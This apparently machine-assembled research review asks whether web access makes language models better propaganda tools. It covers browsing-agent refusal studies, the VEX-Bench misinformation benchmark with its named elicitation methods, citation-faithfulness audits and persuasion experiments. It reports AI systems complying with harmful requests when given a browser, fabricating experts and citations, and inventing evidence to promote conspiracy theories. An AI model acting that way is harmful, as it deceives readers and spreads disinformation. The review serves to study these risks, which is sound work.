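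About half of GPT-4o's attempts failed, but those failures shouldn't count as evidence of safety, because an agent that refused just as often and used websites better would complete more of the tasks. Agents have become much more capable since these models came out, so the completion rates are probably a poor guide to current agents. The refusal rates may be out of date too, but it is harder to guess whether they would now be higher or lower.

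*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares how the same model handles harmful requests in an ordinary chat and when operating a browser, which SafeArena does not. GPT-4o carried out 12% of the requests in chat and 74% with the browser. This is a much larger change than any Yu and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini with search, though the models and requests differ.

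One plausible reason for the gap is that a browsing agent works with screenshots and page code and responds with clicks and typing, which hardly resembles the conversations in which models learn to refuse. Tur and colleagues raise this concern about their own agents. If they are right, the danger comes from letting the model act, and we can infer little from the result about models that only read.

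Yu and colleagues also tested Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, on XSTest. It refused 79% of requests, compared with 88% for their search agent and 97% for the model without tools. Operator is a complete commercial product, so this is not a clean comparison of one model with and without a browser, but the ordering is consistent with web access reducing refusals.

GPT-5.4, the newest flagship model in these comparisons, appears only in the deep research test. The evidence on browsing agents comes mainly from GPT-4o and other models from around the same time.

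### How much of this concerns propaganda

Most of the requests in these benchmarks concern weapons, drugs, hacking and similar dangers, where the harm comes from the information itself. A user who asks for propaganda usually knows what the false claim is and wants a persuasive text, so a finding about bomb-making instructions may not apply to propaganda.

An and colleagues include misinformation among their 16 categories. They describe a marked increase in unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B, which had been safe in that category without documents, but their discussion gives no percentage. Yu and colleagues report only combined results for the SafeArena tasks, and Chen and colleagues do the same for their 313 prompts. RAG-Safety-Bench is the least informative about misinformation, because it has no category for it and deliberately leaves out requests to generate harmful content.

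Only Nawal and colleagues give separate figures for misinformation. The eight open models averaged 2.65 on their 54 misinformation requests in the Agent condition, almost the same as the models' overall average of 2.66. The increases reported for other categories imply that the increase for misinformation was between 0.40 and 0.83 points. Misinformation therefore seems fairly typical for these small models.

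The commercial models' results on misinformation diverge. The table shows how much a page opposing the request changed each model's harm score. This kind of page is the most relevant to propaganda, because a search on a well-known falsehood will often find a page debunking it.

| Model | Change on misinformation requests | Change on all requests except copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.96 | +0.61 |
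| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.67 | +0.39 |
| o4-mini | +0.17 | +0.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.02 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | +0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.44 | +0.22 |

The two Gemini models became considerably more willing to produce misinformation when they had a page arguing against it. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed, and DeepSeek-V3 became less willing, as the checking hypothesis would predict. Each figure rests on a few dozen requests at most, and Nawal and colleagues give no margins of error, so the small differences mean little. The large ones suggest that the effect of a debunk depends heavily on the model, which an average across models would hide.

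In one of their cases, the request was to alter a Wikipedia section to suggest that Ukraine had committed genocide in the Donbas, with citations that looked reputable. Llama-3.1-8B refused when it was given no web page. The researchers then gave it an article from StopFake, a fact-checking site, that debunks the claim that Ukraine committed genocide there by cutting off water to civilians. The model wrote the false passage, with reference numbers that don't appear in the article.

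The passage accuses Ukraine of cutting off water to civilians, a claim that StopFake set out to refute. The model seems to have taken the accusation from StopFake's fact-check and left out the refutation, though Nawal and colleagues attribute the content to the model's memory.

Khan and colleagues' system would probably have treated the same debunking article very differently, because it had to assess the retrieved pages before writing. Llama-3.1-8B had no such step. It received the article with an instruction to write from it, and nothing required it to compare the two.

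## What changes in the text when a falsehood is built on a real source

Llama-3.1-8B built a false passage about Ukraine from details in a true article. Huang and colleagues compared false articles written from a topic alone with false articles made by rewriting a real one. The rewritten articles generally appeared better sourced and contained more true claims, but they also looked easier to check.

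The 60 topics in the VEX-Bench benchmark come from news coverage between January 2025 and March 2026. They are short, neutral phrases such as "Measles resurgence" that name no countries, people or institutions, and they cover health, politics, public safety, finance, identity groups and the environment. Seven models were tested on every topic in both tasks, using seven elicitation methods, or ways of getting a model to comply. The total of 5,880 articles is the number of requests (7 models × 7 methods × 60 topics × 2 tasks), so it includes those the models refused.

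### What the VEX score measures

GPT-5.2 rated each usable article from 1 to 5 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What a high rating means |
|---|---|
| Checkability | The article is full of specific claims that evidence could disprove |
| Harm significance | Believing the article could cause severe, widespread or irreversible harm |
| Source credibility | The article names many authoritative institutions, reports or experts |
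| Imposter legitimacy | The article looks just like real journalism |
| Verification cost | Checking the article would take experts or unpublished data |

Huang and colleagues convert these ratings to percentages, on which a rating of 3 becomes 50. They then combine them with two measures of how often a method works:

VEX score = success rate × non-refusal rate × mean of the five dimensions

The success rate is the share of requests that produced an article in the required format, and the non-refusal rate is the share the model did not refuse. Two human raters also scored 100 articles and agreed fairly well with GPT-5.2, most closely on source credibility. Neither the raters nor GPT-5.2 looked anything up, so the ratings describe how an article appears to someone deciding whether to check it.

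A high VEX score does not mean that an article is persuasive. Specific claims raise the checkability rating because they give fact-checkers more to check, but a specific false claim is also easier to disprove than a vague one. The score also seems to count refusals twice. In every set of results, the non-refusal rate never exceeds the success rate, which suggests that a request with no usable output lowers both. When Kimi-K2.5 received a plain request to rewrite an article, both rates were 28.3%, and multiplying them gives 8.0%. The score is useful for ranking methods, but it understates how much work the methods refused more often would create for fact-checkers.

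### One method in both tasks

The double counting hardly matters for the method called Disinfo Cap, because the models seldom refused it. Its VEX scores for the two tasks are almost the same:

Fabrication: 0.960 × 0.938 × 0.608 ≈ 0.55

Rewriting: 0.955 × 0.945 × 0.636 ≈ 0.57

The articles themselves differed much more than these totals suggest.

| Disinfo Cap | Fabrication | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
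| Checkability | 81.1 | 87.3 |
| Harm significance | 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Source credibility | 55.7 | 66.9 |
| Imposter legitimacy | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Verification cost | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Share of claims supported | 43.9% | 72.4% |

A fact-checking agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with web search, measured the share of supported claims by breaking each article into claims and looking for evidence on each. This share is not part of the VEX score. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, since the agent may have found no evidence either way.

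When the models worked from a real article, their text looked more credible, and most of its claims prove accurate when checked one at a time. The distortion may lie in one altered figure or in what the model left out, and the surest way to find it is to compare the text with the original. The agent that checked the claims was told not to treat the original as special evidence. It found support for about 96% of the claims in the original articles, and the share was about 24 percentage points lower in the rewritten versions.

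Falsified articles can sometimes be caught without comparing them with the originals. Huang and colleagues also scored whether the people, organisations and contact details in each article were real. The originals scored almost 100% and the Disinfo Cap rewrites 27.3%, so looking up the names would have exposed many of the rewrites. Rewrites by the ISC method were harder to catch this way. They scored 72.2% for real names, and the agent found support for 78.7% of their claims.

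The averages also hide large differences between models. The agent found support for 98.0% of the claims in GPT-5.4's Disinfo Cap fabrications, compared with 12.2% for Kimi-K2.5. An article can mislead using only true claims, but GPT-5.4 may have written accurate articles on neutral topics. If so, some of the "misinformation" in the benchmark is not misinformation, and a success rate near 100% overstates what the method achieved.

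### Whether the pattern holds for other methods

The other six methods mostly show the same changes.

| Method | Source credibility, fabrication → rewriting | Verification cost, fabrication → rewriting | Claims supported, fabrication → rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 51.5 → 57.1 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 39.7% → 51.7% |
| Disinfo Cap | 55.7 → 66.9 | 50.2 → 45.4 | 43.9% → 72.4% |
| ISC | 81.1 → 85.0 | 55.4 → 46.5 | 12.4% → 78.7% |
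| JNB | 51.1 → 68.3 | 68.8 → 64.8 | 11.9% → 53.9% |
| Misinfo QA | 79.2 → 88.5 | 48.1 → 40.3 | 53.1% → 76.2% |
| Poisoned RAG | 79.7 → 91.4 | 52.3 → 38.8 | 9.5% → 82.7% |
| PAP | 75.3 → 63.2 | 79.2 → 67.5 | 13.1% → 24.9% |

Source credibility rose for every method except PAP, and the apparent effort of checking fell for every method except Direct. The share of supported claims rose for all seven methods, by 12 to 73 points. Three-quarters of the claims in PAP's rewrites still lacked support, which shows that a real source does not guarantee a mostly true article.

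The models were not consistently more willing to rewrite text than to fabricate it. For plain requests, labelled "Direct", their non-refusal rate fell from 31.9% in fabrication to 15.0% in rewriting, and Grok-4.1-Fast's fell from 61.7% to 6.7%. This is mildly reassuring, since a model might mistake a misleading rewrite for ordinary editing. But these requests were open about their purpose, which a propagandist could hide.

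### Real institutions and invented experts

In the fabrication task, the models had no article to take names from. Between 52% and 90% of the institutions in their articles were real, depending on the model, but only 5% to 36% of the people, at most 24% of the publications and 2% to 6% of the contact details were. A typical fabricated article might therefore attribute an alarming statement to an invented scientist at a real health agency.

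The few real people were mostly famous, such as Jerome Powell of the US Federal Reserve and Gavin Newsom, the governor of California. Real contact details were usually those of public press offices. Invented contact details followed templates, and many of the phone numbers began with 202-555, which looks official because 202 is the area code for Washington, D.C. Each model also reused a small set of expert-sounding names. Huang and colleagues suggest that these repeated names might help identify which model wrote an article.

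The models named real institutions from memory, so a real institution in a false article is poor evidence that its author used search. Web access could help more with people, publications and contact details, which the models mostly got wrong from memory. As a rough indication, when the rewriting task included a source article, the score for real names rose from 41.9% to 72.2% for ISC and from 45.0% to 70.1% for Poisoned RAG, but fell slightly for Direct and PAP.

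An article can name real people and institutions and still make false claims. In one example, Grok-4.1-Fast wrote about a Federal Reserve decision to hold interest rates, and all nine of the people, institutions and contact details that the agent checked were real. Of five claims, only the unanimous vote to keep rates between 5.25% and 5.50% was accurate, and the article later contradicted it by describing a 9–1 vote. The article also put monthly job growth at 151,000, when the official figure was 275,000. Readers could catch that error by checking the official figures, but the names would give them no reason to suspect it.

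### The cost of writing and checking

On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check with the agent, about twelve times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok-4.1-Fast.

Most of that range comes from differences in the cost of writing. Gemini's articles cost 4.34 cents each to write, more than thirty times Grok's 0.13 cents, while the cost of checking an article varied only between about 15 and 22 cents. Grok's ratio of 169 is therefore high mainly because its articles cost so little to write.

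These are the costs of automated checking. A newsroom that had to telephone an agency or consult a specialist would probably spend much more. The published costs also cover fabrication and rewriting together, so they do not show whether the lower verification ratings for rewritten articles lead to savings.

Web access would probably narrow the gap between the cost of writing an article and the cost of checking it, for any propagandist who paid for searches. Searches made up 11.46 of the 17.86 cents spent on checking an article, at an assumed 2.5 cents each. One search costs more than writing the average article. If a model ran as many searches to write an article as the agent ran to check it, writing would cost about 12.9 cents and checking only 1.4 times as much. A propagandist could avoid most of the search cost by using one search for many articles.

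### Why a supplied article is not the same as a search

VEX-Bench is limited as evidence on web access mainly because the models writing the articles did not search. Huang and colleagues describe web search only for the fact-checking agent, so the supplied article stands in for a page that a search might have found.

Supplying articles is an imperfect substitute for a live search. The supplied articles were relevant and almost entirely accurate, whereas a live search on a well-known falsehood would also find pages refuting it. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) examined the sources that four chat assistants cited on topics prone to misinformation. Fact-checking articles made up 16% to 35% of the citations, depending on the assistant.

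A model that rewrites an article will usually keep much of its content, so many of the claims stay true. In the Disinfo Cap rewrites, 72.4% of claims had support. That figure doesn't predict the share of supported claims in fabrications written with search, because a model that looks up details for an invented story doesn't need to preserve any source's content.

In several of the refusal experiments, models fetched pages for harmful requests, but the researchers scored compliance and harm, not whether the claims and citations in the resulting text were accurate. The best measurements of text by models that run their own searches come from honest questions. They can show how well models use real pages when nobody is asking them to mislead.

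### Three kinds of bad citation

Suppose an article claims a vaccine is dangerous. It might cite a study that does not exist, or link to a real health agency page that contains no such claim. Or it might correctly quote the agency's count of reported side effects but leave out the next sentence, where the agency explains that nobody has confirmed that the vaccine caused them.

A citation can be invented, real but not supportive of the claim, or accurate but selective. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, similarly distinguishes inventing sources from using real ones selectively or out of context. Automated tests of links and references mostly catch only invented sources. To notice a selective citation, a reader has to consider what the article omitted as well as what the cited page contains.

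A dead link is a reason to check further, but it does not prove that a model invented the address, because a real page may have gone offline. Rao and colleagues looked for archived copies of dead links and found none for four OpenAI models with search. Those models had probably composed the addresses instead of copying them from search results. But 65% of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once led to real pages.

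### How faithfully models cite real pages

Citations that fail to support a claim are common in ordinary use. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) studied the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 summaries. They then used a language model to split these into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its summary cited.

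About one claim in nine (11.0%) lacked proper support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, and a cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with one another. In one contradiction, a summary described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the software did not read cited posts on social media. If those posts supported every claim in question, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about health and politics, both common subjects of propaganda, were supported more often than average, at 94.8% and 93.7%. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 of the software's verdicts, so the measurement seems sound. Better sources alone would not solve the problem, since Xu and colleagues found little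 relationship between the quality of the sources and how faithfully the summaries represented them.

Other studies report figures that sound much worse, partly because they count whole summaries instead of single claims. The AI company Oumi tested Google's summaries with 1,609 factual questions and found that 91% of the answers were correct, but only 39% were both correct and supported in every detail. Xu and colleagues' data give a similar result when counted by summary, with 41.9% fully supported. A typical summary contains 12 claims, so if one claim in nine is unsupported, most summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim.

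Newer models do not necessarily cite better. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi found that answers in AI Overviews became more accurate when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but that the share of correct answers the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

Longer research reports appear to have a more serious problem. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a search tool and asked them to write cited reports. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right subject. But the cited page supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases, depending on the model.

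This test was stricter than the one for Google's summaries. It checked each claim against the page cited for it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the summary cited. It also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. Some of the failures may therefore be misplaced citations rather than false claims.

Allowing more searching lowered the share of supported claims in the reports. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links remained just as likely to work and to be relevant. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up which fact came from which page when they have too much material.

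A search-equipped model can thus make a poorly researched text look well researched, even when its user wants the truth. Someone who wanted a convincing false article would get the same appearance without any special effort. Any unsupported citations in the article would also be weak evidence of intent to deceive, because honest reports contain so many of them.

None of these tests measures selective citation, because a claim passes if the cited page supports it, whatever else the page contains. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), which examines AI systems as judges of evidence, treats cherry-picking as a separate category, in which a claim is literally true but omits context that would change the reader's impression. A skilfully slanted article would score well on a count of supported claims, so a high share of supported claims in VEX-Bench's rewritten articles is not reassuring.

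### Writing about this week's events

Search makes the largest measured difference to what a model can write about recent news. *LiveNewsBench* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2026) asked nine models 200 questions about events in November and December 2025. Each model answered once from memory and once with up to five searches and five page visits. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | Correct without search | Correct with search |
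|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5% | 60.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.0% | 27.0% |

The questions were deliberately hard and required information from several articles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 53.5% correctly with one search and 82.0% with five. Some models gained less because they used the search tool badly. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, formatted its search commands incorrectly in 44% of cases.

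Models without search sometimes guessed correctly. When asked which US agency had struck a Venezuelan dock, several named the CIA because of its history of covert operations. A plausible guess may be good enough for a propagandist, whose main claim is false anyway. Search adds accurate details, such as the right date, place and officials, which make the false claim harder to pick out.

The Grok article on interest rates shows how a text can go wrong without that detail. The model wrote it in April 2026 on a topic from 2025 and 2026 news, but the article is dated March 20, 2024 and describes a decision from that day. Any reader who followed the news would notice that it was two years old.

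Chatbots with search can now answer questions about news published the same day. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions about that day's BBC stories. The three best answered 94% to 96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in February 2026, but accuracy was 16 to 17 percentage points lower when the chatbots had to write their own answers.

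In over 70% of the errors, the chatbot either failed to find a relevant page or answered from a page about something slightly different. When it found the right article, it almost always extracted the right answer. Accuracy was lowest in Hindi, at 79.3%, because the chatbots often fell back on English sources. A propagandist writing in Hindi might get less reliable local detail from search, but the chatbot would also be less likely to find local reporting that contradicts the story.

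A chatbot may also fail to search when it should. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don’t They?* describes a test by the magazine Wired, which asked several chatbots about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces hours after it happened. ChatGPT denied that he had been captured, an answer Wired attributed to the model's knowledge cutoff.

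*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) used AI to generate 2,000 false claims about 20 events that took place after the knowledge cutoff. Varying how much information the model had about common misinformation strategies made almost no difference to how closely its claims resembled real falsehoods. The experiment didn't test web access, so it doesn't show whether search would have produced a closer match.

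In the other news tests, researchers asked chatbots for correct answers rather than false articles. The closest request to a propagandist's was in one part of the Stanford test, where the researchers added a false detail to each question. Accuracy fell to 70.0% for Grok 4 and 19.0% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro pointed out 80% of the false details but still chose the right answer only 55% of the time. These chatbots had access to current news and no instruction to deceive anyone, but they often built their answers on a user's false premise.

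## Experiments with readers: whether citations and factual detail make falsehoods more believable

Experiments suggest that citations make people trust an AI answer slightly more, and that few people check them. Packing an argument with factual claims seems to matter more, but models can do that without web access. None of the experiments below gave readers the same deliberately false text with and without real citations, so the evidence on whether web access makes falsehoods more believable is indirect.

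The experiments also measure different things. Trust in an answer is a rating of how reliable it seems. Belief in a claim is how likely a person thinks it is that, say, the moon landing was a hoax. An attitude is a preference, such as support for a tax rise, which facts can influence but not refute. A reader can trust an answer more without changing any belief, perhaps because they already agreed with it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found an even wider mix of measures in its field, including policy support, intentions to act and ratings of how effective a message seemed. A 0.4-point rise in trust therefore can't be compared directly with a 12-point rise in belief.

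### One citation, five citations and random citations

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether the mere presence of a citation is enough to raise trust. In March 2024, the researchers asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own choosing to a chatbot. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were cut to three sentences. Participants saw zero, one or five citations with each answer and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

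The website searched Google for each finished answer and attached the top result or the top five as citations, so the cited pages had no part in producing the answers. Some participants instead saw links picked at random from other people's questions. Each citation was only a bracketed number that showed its web address when the mouse passed over it.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came from the first citation, and the difference between one and five was too small to distinguish from chance.

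Ding and colleagues report that the increase held even when the citations were random, but their figures make this less certain. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, relevant citations added 0.39 points compared with none, and random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones. Random citations therefore scored only 0.13 points higher than no citations, a difference that could be due to chance. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, but a trusting person will probably give ten high ratings, so the real margins of error are wider than the published ones.

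But the 0.27-point penalty for random citations seems too large to come only from readers who checked them. Random and relevant citations looked identical until a reader hovered over them, and nobody did so for 90% of the answers. To produce the average gap, the readers who did check would have had to rate answers with random citations nearly three points lower. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, less than a point below cited answers in general. Much of the penalty may therefore come from chance differences between the groups.

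A reader who never checks the citations sees only a numeral, whether the source is random or relevant, so both kinds should have the same effect. This reasoning supports the team's conclusion better than their regression does. It also suggests that a propagandist who only wants to impress readers gains little by finding relevant sources.

### Whether checking lowers trust or distrust prompts checking

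Ding and colleagues counted a check whenever a participant hovered over a citation, which showed the web address but not the page itself. Even by this generous measure, people checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least once. The share was 25% among people who saw one citation per answer and 58% among those who saw five, although five citations also gave people more chances to hover over one by accident.

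People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The paper's abstract describes this as a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which sounds as though checking lowered their trust. But in the theory behind the experiment, people check because they already have doubts. The theory comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, who described trust as a kind of "anti-monitoring". For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't stand over the car while the mechanic works on it.

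The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because participants chose what to check. The second explanation fits better with another result, that trust in later answers did not fall after a check, even when the check had turned up a random link. If checking damaged trust, a link unrelated to the question should have lowered trust in later answers too. But a person might trust one answer less and still trust the chatbot, and many people may not have read the link's address closely enough to notice that it was unrelated.

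To measure the effect of checking, researchers have to control who checks. Aslett and colleagues came closer to doing this in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Nature, 2024). In five experiments, they found that searching online to evaluate a false news article made people more likely to believe it. A browser extension recorded the search results, and the effect appeared mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality information. This can happen in a data void, where few reliable pages exist on a subject and unreliable ones fill the results.

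This is evidence against the checking hypothesis, at least when the checker is an ordinary reader and the story is new. But searching for a story is different from following its citations. Following citations doesn't depend on what a search engine returns, though very few people do it.

### References in AI search answers

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) used fixed answers and a much larger sample than Ding and colleagues, whose participants all asked different questions. In spring 2024 they recruited 4,927 Americans and showed them answers that Google's AI search had given to nine questions, on subjects such as gun control, immigration and vaccines. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on seven-point scales for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness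 and trustworthiness, which Li and Aral averaged into a trust score.

References had small effects, raising the trust score by 0.09 points and people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12. Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer, which Li and Aral tried with another group, changed trust more, lowering it by 0.16 points. The effect of references looks very secure in the main analysis, but Li and Aral also ran a stricter test, repeatedly reshuffling people among the groups to see what chance alone would produce. Effects as large as those of references appeared in about 3% of the reshuffles for trust and 4% for sharing.

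According to the abstract, references increase trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". The test of this was mild, because each person saw three altered answers, and Li and Aral had replaced only one reference in each with a bad one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. For most of the questions, the bad link was broken or invalid. For two, it led to a working page on an irrelevant topic, which is closer to what a careless propagandist might cite. The margin of error for those two is about 0.13 points, so irrelevant links could have cancelled the whole benefit of references without the experiment detecting it.

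Two of Google's answers contained errors. The answer about how governments fight inflation included measures for fighting deflation and cited an article about them. References still raised people's trust in this answer. The answer about adult vaccines recommended a booster for ages 19 to 26, although the page it cited gave a much wider range. References made no detectable difference to people's trust in that answer. These are the closest that any of the experiments here come to testing a false text with real citations, but there are only two of them, and nobody wrote them to deceive.

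People shown references spent about six seconds longer on each question and made roughly one extra click for every three questions. Li and Aral counted all clicks on the page, not only those on references, so it is unclear how many people opened a source. They found no sign that participants noticed a bad reference in the first answer they read, when participants were taking the most time.

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people using Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Participants found answers more trustworthy when they had citations, but felt no need to check the citations. When they did check a fact, they often went to the same sources Copilot had used, so the check was not very independent. Even academic peer reviewers tend to presume that citations are right until something makes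 them suspicious, according to *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026).

### Citations that help readers catch errors

Citations can also help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes a chatbot that analyses data and gives each claim a citation that opens a small window with the steps and results behind it. In one experiment, participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had these citations than when they had no explanation. In another, participants tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate when they had the citations.

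The main difference from Ding and colleagues' numerals is probably the effort of checking. The data chatbot shows the evidence for a specific claim beside it, whereas a reader of an ordinary article has to open a page, find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim. The chatbot's research team gives a similar reason why its citations worked better than showing people the program code, which contains the same evidence in a less accessible form.

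In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to choose the more trustworthy of two answers, one of which was objectively better. Explanations, including information about the sources, made people more likely to choose the better answer. Clear writing, practical usefulness and people's prior knowledge also influenced the choice. A language model can give a false text clarity and practical usefulness as easily as it can a true one.

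*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for judging AI answers: the source document, passages retrieved from it, and an explanation by a language model. People accepted more answers when they had the model's explanation, and this was associated with poorer detection of errors. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the documents, but they placed more trust in the AI that had written the answers.

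All of these designs rely on the page's builder wanting readers to find mistakes. A propagandist controls how a false article looks and can cite sources with bare numerals, but a search engine or social network that displays the article could still put the cited passage next to the claim.

### Factual detail and political persuasion

Web access gives a model facts as well as links, and those facts might make its propaganda more persuasive. An earlier experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, cited in *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), provides a baseline. It tested propaganda written by GPT-3, an early model without web access. Of the people who read the propaganda, 43.5% agreed with its main claim, compared with 24.4% of a control group.

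*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in Science, is the largest study of what makes such models persuasive. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, most of whom discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The outcome was the change in people's agreement with that position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group.

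Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, moral arguments and simply being as persuasive as possible. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, shifting attitudes by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to persuade. Strategies that led models to make more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the experimenters did not directly control the number of claims, and an instruction to use facts may also change an argument's tone and structure.

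More claims also meant more false ones. The fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the accurate share for a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to concentrate on information. The 500 conversations that the team predicted would be most persuasive averaged 22 claims each, of which 30% were inaccurate, and shifted attitudes by 15.9 points.

The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of trying to make many claims, and do not themselves make a message more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one large open model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, and it became no more persuasive. Across the other conditions, false claims gave no additional persuasive advantage once the total number of claims was taken into account.

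The models doing the persuading probably had no web access, since Hackenburg and colleagues mention search only for the model that checked the claims afterwards. The many factual claims that made the arguments persuasive, despite frequent errors, therefore probably came from the models' training data.

A follow-up with newer models, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), strengthens the finding. It compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with people, among them debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The models shifted attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the debaters' typing speed and message length, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the advantage over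 coached debaters disappeared.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, which leaves hardly any time for a search.

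Neither study compares persuasion with and without web access, but together they suggest that the difference might be small. Search would mostly make the facts more accurate, and accuracy did little to persuade people who couldn't check the facts during a chat. Accuracy might matter more in a published article, which readers can take time over and experts can examine for errors.

An article also has less influence than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a 200-word AI message shifted attitudes by about 7 points, and a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, most of them about ten months later.

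### True facts in support of a false conclusion

Support for a policy can't be true or false, so a model can argue for either side with accurate facts. A conspiracy theory is harder to argue for honestly. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. They measured belief in the theory on a 100-point scale. The first three of their four experiments used different versions of GPT-4o.

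| GPT-4o version | False claims when promoting the theory | Change in belief after promotion | Change in belief after debunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | +4.6 | −11.0 |

The first two versions were about as good at promoting a theory as at debunking it. Telling the model to be accurate reduced its ability to promote a theory by almost two-thirds and left its ability to debunk one roughly unchanged.

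Part of this drop came from the model not following its instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, the accurate version did not really argue for it. Often it began with true facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief in these conversations fell by 14.4 points. The checking hypothesis predicts much the same result when a model has good information, although here the model relied on an instruction and its own memory, not on retrieved pages.

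When the accurate version did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard version's effect. It used suggestive facts and left out context, which is called paltering. Most of the claims in all three versions were true. A text can therefore mislead people with few or no false statements.

This seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that accuracy hardly matters. The number of substantive claims per conversation was nearly the same in all three experiments, at 12 to 13, so a lack of claims doesn't explain the weaker effect. The most likely explanation is that there are many true arguments for and against a tax, but far fewer for the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people. If so, accurate information from the web would help someone pushing a political opinion more than someone inventing an event.

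Making more false claims did not make the newer models more persuasive either. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues explicitly allowed four models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories the most, by 23.2 points, with 40.7% of its claims false. Gemini 3 Pro raised it by 16.1 points, with 88.6% false. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

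People's behaviour did not closely follow their beliefs. Conversations with the three models that promoted the theories raised the share of people willing to post in support of the theories by at most about 9 percentage points, while debunking conversations lowered it by about 24 points. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the model's false claims brought belief to 5.8 points below its original level, though readers of propaganda seldom get such a thorough rebuttal straight away.

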